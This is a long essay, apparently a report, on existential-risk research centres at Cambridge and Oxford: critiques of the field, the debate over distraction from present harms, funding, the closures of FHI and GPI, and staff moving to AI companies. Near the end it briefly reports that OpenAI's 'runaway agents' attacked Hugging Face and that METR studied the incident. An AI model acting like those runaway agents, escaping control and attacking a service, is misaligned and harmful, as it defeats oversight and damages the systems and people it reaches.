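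The first three are hard to oppose. For the fourth, Cremer and Kemp rely partly on a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a varied group of problem-solvers does better than a group of the individually best ones. But in that model, everyone rates a given solution the same way. A varied group can pool its knowledge about whether an AI system will escape, but the model doesn't cover how people with different values, such as a transhumanist and a farmer, should settle what the future is for. They can vote, but a fair vote may not produce an especially wise decision.

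An assembly also consists of living people, so even a perfectly representative one could decide to enjoy the benefits of AI and leave the danger to future generations. Cremer and Kemp reply that citizens tend to be more averse to risk than their governments, and the recent American poll on the pace of AI supports this. So democratic control would probably make AI policy more cautious in 2026, but public opinion may change.

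### Are academics free to speculate?

Cremer and Kemp want the field to rely less on speculation, but Adrian Currie, a philosopher of science who had worked at CSER, thought ordinary science allowed too little of it. In *Existential risk, creativity & well-adapted science* (2018), he called a science "well-adapted" when its incentives suit the problem. Existential risks from new technology cut across disciplines, and researchers have no series of past cases to learn from. Currie argued that progress therefore needs creative researchers who try ideas far from established results. Journals, funders and hiring committees mostly reward work that builds on those results.

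A researcher on a three-year contract might have to choose between two projects. One will almost certainly produce two respectable papers. The other has a 10% chance of producing an important new method and will otherwise produce nothing. The researcher has to apply for jobs soon, so choosing the second would be unwise. But if ten researchers each took on a different project with those odds, there would be a 65% chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The field therefore needs projects that are too risky for individual researchers to choose.

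Evidence supports at least part of this. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) found that the more widely a proposal to an Australian research council ranged across disciplines, the less likely it was to be funded. The ten-year grant for CFI was a partial remedy. But Britain's research assessment rewards universities for effects they can document within a few years, which encourages a centre to choose work that ministers will quote.

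The danger of Currie's proposal is that a bad idea in this subject may never be proved wrong. A chemist who tries something bold soon finds out whether it works, but nobody can run the experiment on human extinction. If a centre rewards boldness and can't check the results, it may reward the most alarming story. Currie and the two reformers can both be right if they are talking about different stages. A centre can let a researcher spend six months on a peculiar idea, but it should ask for much more evidence before it urges a government to spend a billion pounds on it.

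### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The most common public criticism is that work on superintelligence takes time away from work on biased algorithms, faked images or surveillance. A 2023 *Nature* editorial made a version of this argument. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the argument from such articles in two steps. The first is that talk of existential risk has the effects the editorial criticised, such as attracting investment and letting technology executives dominate the debate. The second is that those effects distract people from the harm AI does now.

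Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either step. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains this more simply than talk of doom does. Even if such talk did attract money, some of the money could go towards fixing present problems. (One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction risk, so critics may want a second opinion.)

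In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim with three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. They assigned each participant to read five headlines about AI destroying humanity, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits or, in the control group, none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

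The table shows how the ratings changed, compared with the control group, among people who had read about existential risk.

| | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,000 (US) | 3,000 (half US, half UK) | 4,800 (US) |
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
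| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the figures in the last three rows would be negative, but only one is. That drop, of 0.42 points in May, narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it didn't reappear in June. The February increase in concern about immediate harm met that standard, so on that measure the frightening headlines also made people slightly more worried about AI's present harms. In every group of the June study, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

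This is good evidence against a simple claim about individual readers. It doesn't show what years of such headlines might do, and the participants came from an online panel balanced for politics and gender, not from a random sample of the public. More importantly, a member of parliament can worry about two risks at once, but money and time are limited. A committee that devotes its only AI hearing of the year to extinction can't also use it to examine welfare algorithms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure well-documented harms.

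Stephen Cave of CFI and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER, the two Cambridge centres, had argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the two camps were wrong to treat each other as rivals. Researchers may need the same techniques to explain a present system's decisions and to control a much more capable system, and rules that governments adopt now will shape what they can do later. Other researchers have since developed parts of this argument. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways existing kinds of AI could add to dangers from other sources, without any superintelligence. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should draw no sharp line between catastrophic harms and the rest.

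Joint work is the best answer wherever one remedy serves both purposes. An independent inspector with the power to test a company's models could look for racial bias and for dangerous hacking skills on the same visit. But joint work doesn't enlarge the budget, so a funder with one grant to give must still choose between a study of unfair benefit decisions and a study of deceptive superintelligence. The case for joint work doesn't help with that choice.

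Critics have lately been less inclined to ask people to stop talking about extinction. In an Oxford comment of October 2026, *AI's existential crisis*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue that if companies say their technology might threaten humanity's existence, the public that funds and fuels it should demand more than promises of economic growth. This reverses the old complaint that such warnings help the companies avoid regulation. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* raises a different concern, that the industry has set the terms of the debate and that journalists treat its employees as the only experts. University centres could provide other experts if they are willing to contradict the companies.

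### Eugenics and utopia

The harshest criticism concerns where the field's ideas came from. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the drive to build AGI grew out of seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, whose initials make up the name. They trace the bundle to early twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society.

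Gebru and Torres think the old attitudes survive in the ranking of people by intelligence and in the hope of a perfected successor species. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks listed "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children, though he added that other developments would probably make the issue irrelevant. In 2023 he apologised for a racist email he wrote in 1996. Gebru and Torres say that the pursuit of utopia has let AI companies excuse the harm they do to poorly paid workers and to people their systems misjudge.

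The usual reply is that an idea's origins don't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who founded much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, and nobody rejects a correlation for that reason. I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines doesn't depend on any view about which people are superior. The bundle also groups people who hope to build superintelligence quickly with people who want governments to forbid it. Price and Rees presented CSER as a way to protect humanity as it is. Torres has written a history of the field with SJ Beard, a CSER researcher.

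History can still be a reason to look harder at a particular assumption. When researchers write about "humanity's potential", it is fair to ask who decided what counts as fulfilling it and which lives they had in mind. Cremer and Kemp ask the same question more persuasively because they don't rely on anyone's ancestry.

Gebru and Torres also make a practical argument that doesn't depend on the history. They say nobody can fully test a system meant to do everything because, unlike a bridge or a drug, it has no stated purpose to test it against. They would prefer systems built for particular jobs. Many of the people they place in the bundle want the same thing because they fear extinction.

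### Have the centres changed?

In 2013, Price described CSER's subject as dangers that people create through technology, and the founders talked mostly about AI and synthetic biology. S.M. Amadae, the centre's director since March 2025, is a political scientist. According to the University of Cambridge's *Sonja Amadae*, Amadae works on nuclear war, climate change and collective action, and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. In May 2026, the University of Cambridge helped launch an open course on nuclear weapons, and Amadae warned that a new arms race might be under way.

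This looks much like the field Cremer and Kemp asked for, with familiar dangers and more attention to the institutions that fail to control them. But the centre hired specialists in environmental tipping points in its first years, and its horizon scans had covered epidemics and biological weapons long before the critique had any effect. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also explains the new interest in nuclear war more simply than an academic paper does. AI remains on the agenda too. Amadae and Shahar Avin have written together about machine learning in nuclear weapons systems, and Amadae is finishing a book on "computational tyranny".

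CSER did give its critics a hearing. Kemp was on its staff when the paper appeared, and in 2024 Cremer and Kemp's critique became the second chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, a collection largely by CSER researchers. The centre has also worked with outsiders. *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk*, by Beard, Cooke and colleagues (2023), has 14 authors, including Kemp and someone from the international Red Cross federation. However, their university affiliations are all in Britain, Germany and Australia, so the range of professions has widened more than the range of countries. There is little sign of the boldest reform, in which citizens would approve recommendations before ministers heard them.

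CFI has moved further. Its first projects, on autonomous weapons, transparent algorithms and democracy, already dealt with the present but covered little outside rich countries. Its executive director is now Rachel Adams, who wrote *The New Empire of AI*, a book on global inequality. According to Globethics' *Rachel Adams*, she also helped lead the drafting of the African Union's AI strategy and researches decolonisation, gender and human rights. Her interests aren't the same as the centre's output, however, and CFI researchers also produced the study that predicts how AI models will do on new tasks.

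Inequality becomes a question about later generations if AI makes today's distribution of power very hard to change. Suppose a few companies in two countries own the systems that do most of the world's work. A child born in Malawi in 2150 would then live under arrangements that nobody in Malawi had any part in choosing, and might be unable to change them. Here Adams's subject overlaps with the older worry about lock-in, and the centre is well placed to study the overlap.

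The shift also has a drawback. Many universities already employ people who study nuclear strategy, climate policy and inequality, but very few employ anyone to study how a superintelligent machine might kill everybody. Price wanted Cambridge to have a "red team" for that reason. If the red team moves to better-documented dangers, most of the people still studying the worst case will work for AI companies, and the public will depend even more on the industry's own experts. Prospect already complains about this dependence.

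## Who pays for such centres, and why have some closed?

A centre of this kind needs both funding and its university's permission to continue. Oxford had two institutes studying the far future in early 2024, and both had closed by August 2025, while the two Cambridge centres were still open. A lack of money alone can't explain the difference, because Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) never managed to spend a large part of its biggest grant.

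### How FHI paid its way

FHI began in 2005 as a three-year project. James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology, gave Oxford more than £70 million that year, and a small part of it paid for Nick Bostrom and three other researchers. One of them, Anders Sandberg, later wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), which names the main funders listed in the table.

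| Funder | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | £2.5 million, 2006 to 2014 | The first staff, then work on future technology |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million, 2013 to 2016 | Research on errors that many insurers share |
| Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million, 2015 | AI safety research |
| European Research Council | €2 million | Research on decisions under extreme uncertainty |
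| Open Philanthropy, an American foundation | £14.9 million, 2017 and 2018 | Almost anything within FHI's mission |

The early funders influenced what FHI studied. An EU grant paid its researchers to write about human enhancement, and Amlin paid them to ask whether insurers who use the same catastrophe models might fail together. Sandberg recalls that the researchers sometimes worked on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills".

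Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) attracted donors who already shared his concerns. Open Philanthropy's two grants came to more than three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) by 2016. The institute grew to about 40 staff, who could now choose their own subjects but depended heavily on one foundation.

### Why Oxford closed it

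The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, although most of its staff weren't philosophers, and in time it grew larger than the faculty. In its closing statement, FHI blames "increasing administrative headwinds" for its closure. The faculty stopped FHI from raising money or hiring in 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

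*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, describes each side's complaints. FHI's staff found the university painfully slow. Even after the funder and the university had approved one small grant, getting it into FHI's account took as much work as reading and writing 308 emails. During the pandemic, Jan Kulveit led an FHI project that forecast the spread of COVID-19, and a donor offered to pay for worldwide forecasts. Kulveit's team needed outside software engineers, but accepting the money on those terms proved too difficult, so the expansion never happened.

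The faculty thought FHI was careless. Its staff used the wrong email service, travelled without risk assessments and forgot to cancel a visitor's SIM card, which left the faculty with the bill. These offences were minor, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed FHI before he helped start CSER, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Sandberg concedes that the institute put too little effort into university politics. When Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021, he wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

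Two later scandals did further damage. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had promised large sums to longtermist causes, turned out to be a fraud in late 2022. In January 2023, Bostrom's racist email from 1996 became public. The university suspended him, investigated, and told him that August that it did not consider him a racist. Neither scandal can have caused the hiring freeze, which began about two years earlier. According to Bostrom, the university told him that it was closing FHI because it couldn't spare the staff to manage it, and that the email had nothing to do with the decision.

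In its public statement, the university says only that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research". The faculty's chair declined to comment to Ough, so nearly all the detail comes from people who worked at FHI. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, reports that Bostrom also complained of a "pressure to conform". The faculty may have disliked FHI's ideas as well as its paperwork, but the evidence that it disliked the paperwork is much better, because former FHI managers confirm it.

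FHI's contracts made it easy to close. Because Oxford can rarely dismiss anyone, FHI hired people for two or three years at a time and offered an extension to only about 30% of them. This let Bostrom take chances on unusual candidates, but it also meant the faculty could empty the institute without dismissing anyone. If an institute has staggered three-year contracts and cannot renew them or hire replacements, it loses about a third of its original staff each year and is empty after three. FHI shrank more slowly because the faculty sometimes allowed exceptions.

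FHI's researchers also had no duty to teach. Bostrom wanted to protect them from distractions, and the arrangement probably helped their work. But it also meant that the university could close FHI without having to find anyone to take over a degree course.

Senior staff discussed appointing a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research, moving FHI to the Faculty of Physics or a college, and leaving Oxford altogether. Many didn't want to lose the university's name. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, had already left in 2021 and is now an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Bostrom told Ough he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

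### A more respectable institute closes too

Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI), founded in 2018, behaved more like an ordinary academic department than FHI did. Its philosophers and economists published in standard journals, and its staff or affiliates wrote much of the work on longtermism discussed earlier, including papers by Greaves, MacAskill and Thorstad. In November 2024 Ough pointed out that GPI had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy, and called it "less zany than FHI and more academically legible". The comparison suggests, but does not prove, that FHI would have survived if it had behaved more like GPI.

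The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed eight months later. Its farewell page gives no reason for the closure. Like FHI, GPI had relied on Open Philanthropy, which recommended two grants worth £2.4 million for its running costs after an earlier grant of £2.1 million. Its second director, Vivalt, was on leave from the University of Toronto, and wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she would return there in the autumn to teach.

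GPI may have lost its funding or the university's support, or its leaders may have chosen to close it. Without knowing which, nobody can blame the Faculty of Philosophy for both closures. But GPI's closure shows that publishing in respectable journals and having a rich donor aren't enough to keep an institute open.

### Cambridge after 2016

The Cambridge centres, CSER and CFI, also started on temporary funding. Since 2023 both have been part of the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH), which exists to study technology and society. FHI depended on a department with a different purpose and different standards for good work. CSER and CFI are much less likely to seem out of place in ITH, though they could still compete with each other for its posts.

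The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) has had trouble keeping a director. Its *CSER new Director* (2023) announced that Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, would start that July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023), which describes a $1 million grant, the institute's support had allowed CSER to fund the post for five years. Connelly left after about a year and a half to become Columbia's vice dean for AI initiatives.

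The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's job advertisement, *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), offered the next director an initial term of only one year, full-time or part-time, and invited applicants to come on loan from another employer. It doesn't explain what happened to the five-year post. The new director would have to raise money and help "secure longevity for the Centre within the University". S. M. Amadae, who has tenure at the University of Helsinki, arrived in March 2025 and was still director in spring 2026.

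Connelly, Amadae and GPI's second director all had secure positions at other universities. Such a position makes a director more independent, because someone with a job to return to has less to fear from a donor or a dean. But the arrangement also lets the host university avoid committing itself, and the centre has to start again whenever the director leaves.

The Cambridge advertisement said CSER could make a case for a permanent director if its new master's degree, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, succeeded. The degree's first students were due to start in October 2025.

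Teaching helps a centre survive because students bring in money every year. Suppose 25 students each pay £20,000. If the university keeps half, the centre gets £250,000, enough for about three lecturers at £80,000 each, including pensions and tax. That's less than a large grant, but it doesn't end on a fixed date. The university also has to teach the students it has admitted, and if it gives the lecturers permanent posts, it can't simply wait for their contracts to run out.

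The protection is limited because a Cambridge MPhil normally takes less than a year, so the university could stop admitting students and have no one left to teach within months. The income also depends on finding another 25 applicants every year. A centre that relies on this income may choose subjects that attract students over the neglected risks it exists to study, and its staff will have less time for research than FHI's researchers, who lacked the protection that teaching provides.

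CFI has gone further in this direction. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page lists an associate professor who directs a CFI master's course. CFI's director of admissions, Lucius Caviola, is an assistant professor who used to study the psychology of human extinction at GPI. CFI opened in October 2016 with a grant meant to last ten years. Unless the Leverhulme Trust has extended the grant or another funder has replaced it, CFI will have to rely more on fees and new donors from now on.

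CFI also divides the director's job. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's announcement, *Dr Rachel Adams*, names Adams as executive director, while Stephen Cave remains academic director and also helps run the institute. FHI's staff considered a similar division, but probably too late. Dividing the job won't prevent every quarrel with a university, but it makes one person responsible for dealing with the university while another thinks about the research.

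### Can the donors be trusted?

In 2021 Jaan Tallinn, CSER's co-founder and early donor, led Anthropic's first large round of investment. If CSER's researchers concluded that companies like Anthropic should stop building more powerful models, following their advice could cost Tallinn a great deal of money.

That looks bad, but Tallinn's behaviour doesn't fit a simple commercial motive. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. He could have sincere fears about AI and still have a financial interest in the company he considers safest. Readers of CSER's work on AI companies should know about both.

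A bigger worry is that donors choose people who already agree with them. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn helped found, campaigns about the dangers of AI and paid for CSER's director. A donor can shape the field without telling researchers what to conclude, by funding the ones who think extinction is likely and ignoring the rest. Each researcher would be honest, but the field as a whole would sound more certain than it should.

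The evidence of this at CSER is mixed. Connelly was an odd choice for a donor who wanted only alarm, since his book *Fatal Misconception* criticised the movement to stop a "population explosion" that experts had expected to bring famine. Amadae works mainly on nuclear war and collective action. But when Cremer and Kemp published their critique of the field in 2021, they said they had lost friends and mentors, partly through disagreements about whether funders would stop supporting them and their institutions. Their account is evidence that people feared losing funding, but it doesn't show that anyone lost it.

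GPI provides the best evidence against direct control by funders. Open Philanthropy supported GPI as part of its work on global catastrophic risks, yet Thorstad, while on GPI's staff, published papers arguing that longtermists had greatly overestimated the value of preventing extinction. But we can't tell from one well-known dissenter how many less confident researchers kept quiet.

A centre can also try to influence its university through a donor. FHI's leaders asked Open Philanthropy to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. According to FHI staff, the university did not welcome this. Oxford was arguably right to resist a donor who wanted to rearrange its departments, even if FHI was right about the emails.

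Cambridge has a committee that examines large gifts, many journals ask authors to declare who paid them, and English law protects academics who express controversial opinions. These general safeguards work best against crude interference, such as a donor demanding a different conclusion, but do little when a researcher never proposes a project because it might upset a funder. Having several funders with different views and publishing a list of every donor's and senior researcher's interests in AI companies would help more.

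### When staff join the companies

Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role* reports that Henry Shevlin, CFI's associate director, would join Google DeepMind in May 2026 to work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for AGI. Shevlin led CFI's teaching, which does more than any of its other activities to secure the centre's future, and he planned to continue teaching and research there part-time.

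Such an arrangement is useful because Shevlin can tell a company things it might not hear from its own engineers, and can bring back a better idea of how the company makes decisions. Philosophers who study AI without ever talking to its developers can easily waste years on the wrong problem.

But CFI may have to judge his other employer, Google DeepMind. In 2025, Varsity notes, 60 members of parliament signed a letter raising concerns that the company had broken international safety commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. A researcher on the company's payroll would find it awkward to investigate such a complaint, and an investigation that cleared the company would convince few people. The obvious precaution is for anyone with a company job to stay out of such work. This is manageable for one person, but much harder if half the senior staff have similar jobs, because the centre would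 have far fewer people left to investigate.

Nothing in Varsity's report suggests that Shevlin has softened his views for Google. It's also hard to blame academics for leaving, since a company can pay far more than a university. FHI had to hire new recruits on Oxford's pay scale, no matter how much its donors offered.

### Who can do what in 2026

Much of the work the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) started has moved elsewhere. Jan Leike, for instance, worked on AI safety at FHI, then OpenAI, then Anthropic. In its closing statement, FHI says that AI companies, government agencies and non-profits now study topics that were once marginal even in a philosophy department. The table compares what these organisations can usually offer a researcher.

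| | Access to leading AI models | Computing power | Pay | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University centre | Mostly what any customer can get | Little | Lowest, on a university scale | Greatest, apart from conditions in grants |
| Company laboratory | Full, including unreleased models | Most | Highest | The company decides |
| Non-profit | More than a customer, if a company agrees | Usually modest | Varies with its donors | Good, but companies may set terms for access |
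| Government institute | Some unreleased models, usually by agreement | Can be large | Usually below company pay | Limited by ministers and state secrets |

University researchers can still do useful experiments with little access to the models they study. Zhou and colleagues at CFI needed only the models' answers to test questions, not details of their training. But they worked with Microsoft, which shows how hard it is for a university to do large studies of AI alone.

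Non-profits can work faster. METR published its findings about OpenAI's runaway agents within about six weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. But METR needed OpenAI's cooperation to study the agents' messages and reasoning. A company can choose not to cooperate next time, so an outside evaluator may hesitate to criticise it harshly.

A government could solve this by making companies open their records, if it had the legal power. Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, has tested leading models before release, but through voluntary agreements. It also answers to ministers, who can change its priorities. When they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

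The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016, is a more secure kind of university centre. Open Philanthropy paid most of its starting costs, as it later paid for much of FHI. But Russell was already a professor of computer science, in a department that wanted to teach AI and had plenty of students. If CHAI lost all its grants, he could still supervise doctorates on how to make machines serve human aims. Its weakness is that companies hire its best students. Rohin Shah, for example, earned his doctorate there and went on to lead safety research at Google DeepMind.

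Cambridge seems to be copying part of this design in its Centre for Human-Inspired AI, a newer centre within the Institute for Technology and Humanity. According to the institute, the centre's executive director is also a university assistant professor, and its staff include teaching fellows and an assistant professor of trustworthy AI. In late 2024, by contrast, CSER was still hoping to make the case for a permanent director's post.

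This design suits computer science better than the study of extinction. Students and employers want courses in machine learning whether or not anyone worries about the distant future, but hardly any department would appoint a permanent lecturer in existential risk without a centre to argue for it. CSER's master's degree is a test of whether enough students want the subject for Cambridge to treat it as an ordinary university subject.

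If it passes, the centre could take on work that suits nobody else. After another incident like the one at Hugging Face, the company would have the records, a non-profit might examine them within weeks, and a government might change the rules. Five years later, someone should still be studying whether the new rules worked and why the warnings failed, as historians still do with *Challenger*. A lecturer with a permanent post can spend those five years on these questions and publish the answers even if they embarrass the company, the non-profit and the government.
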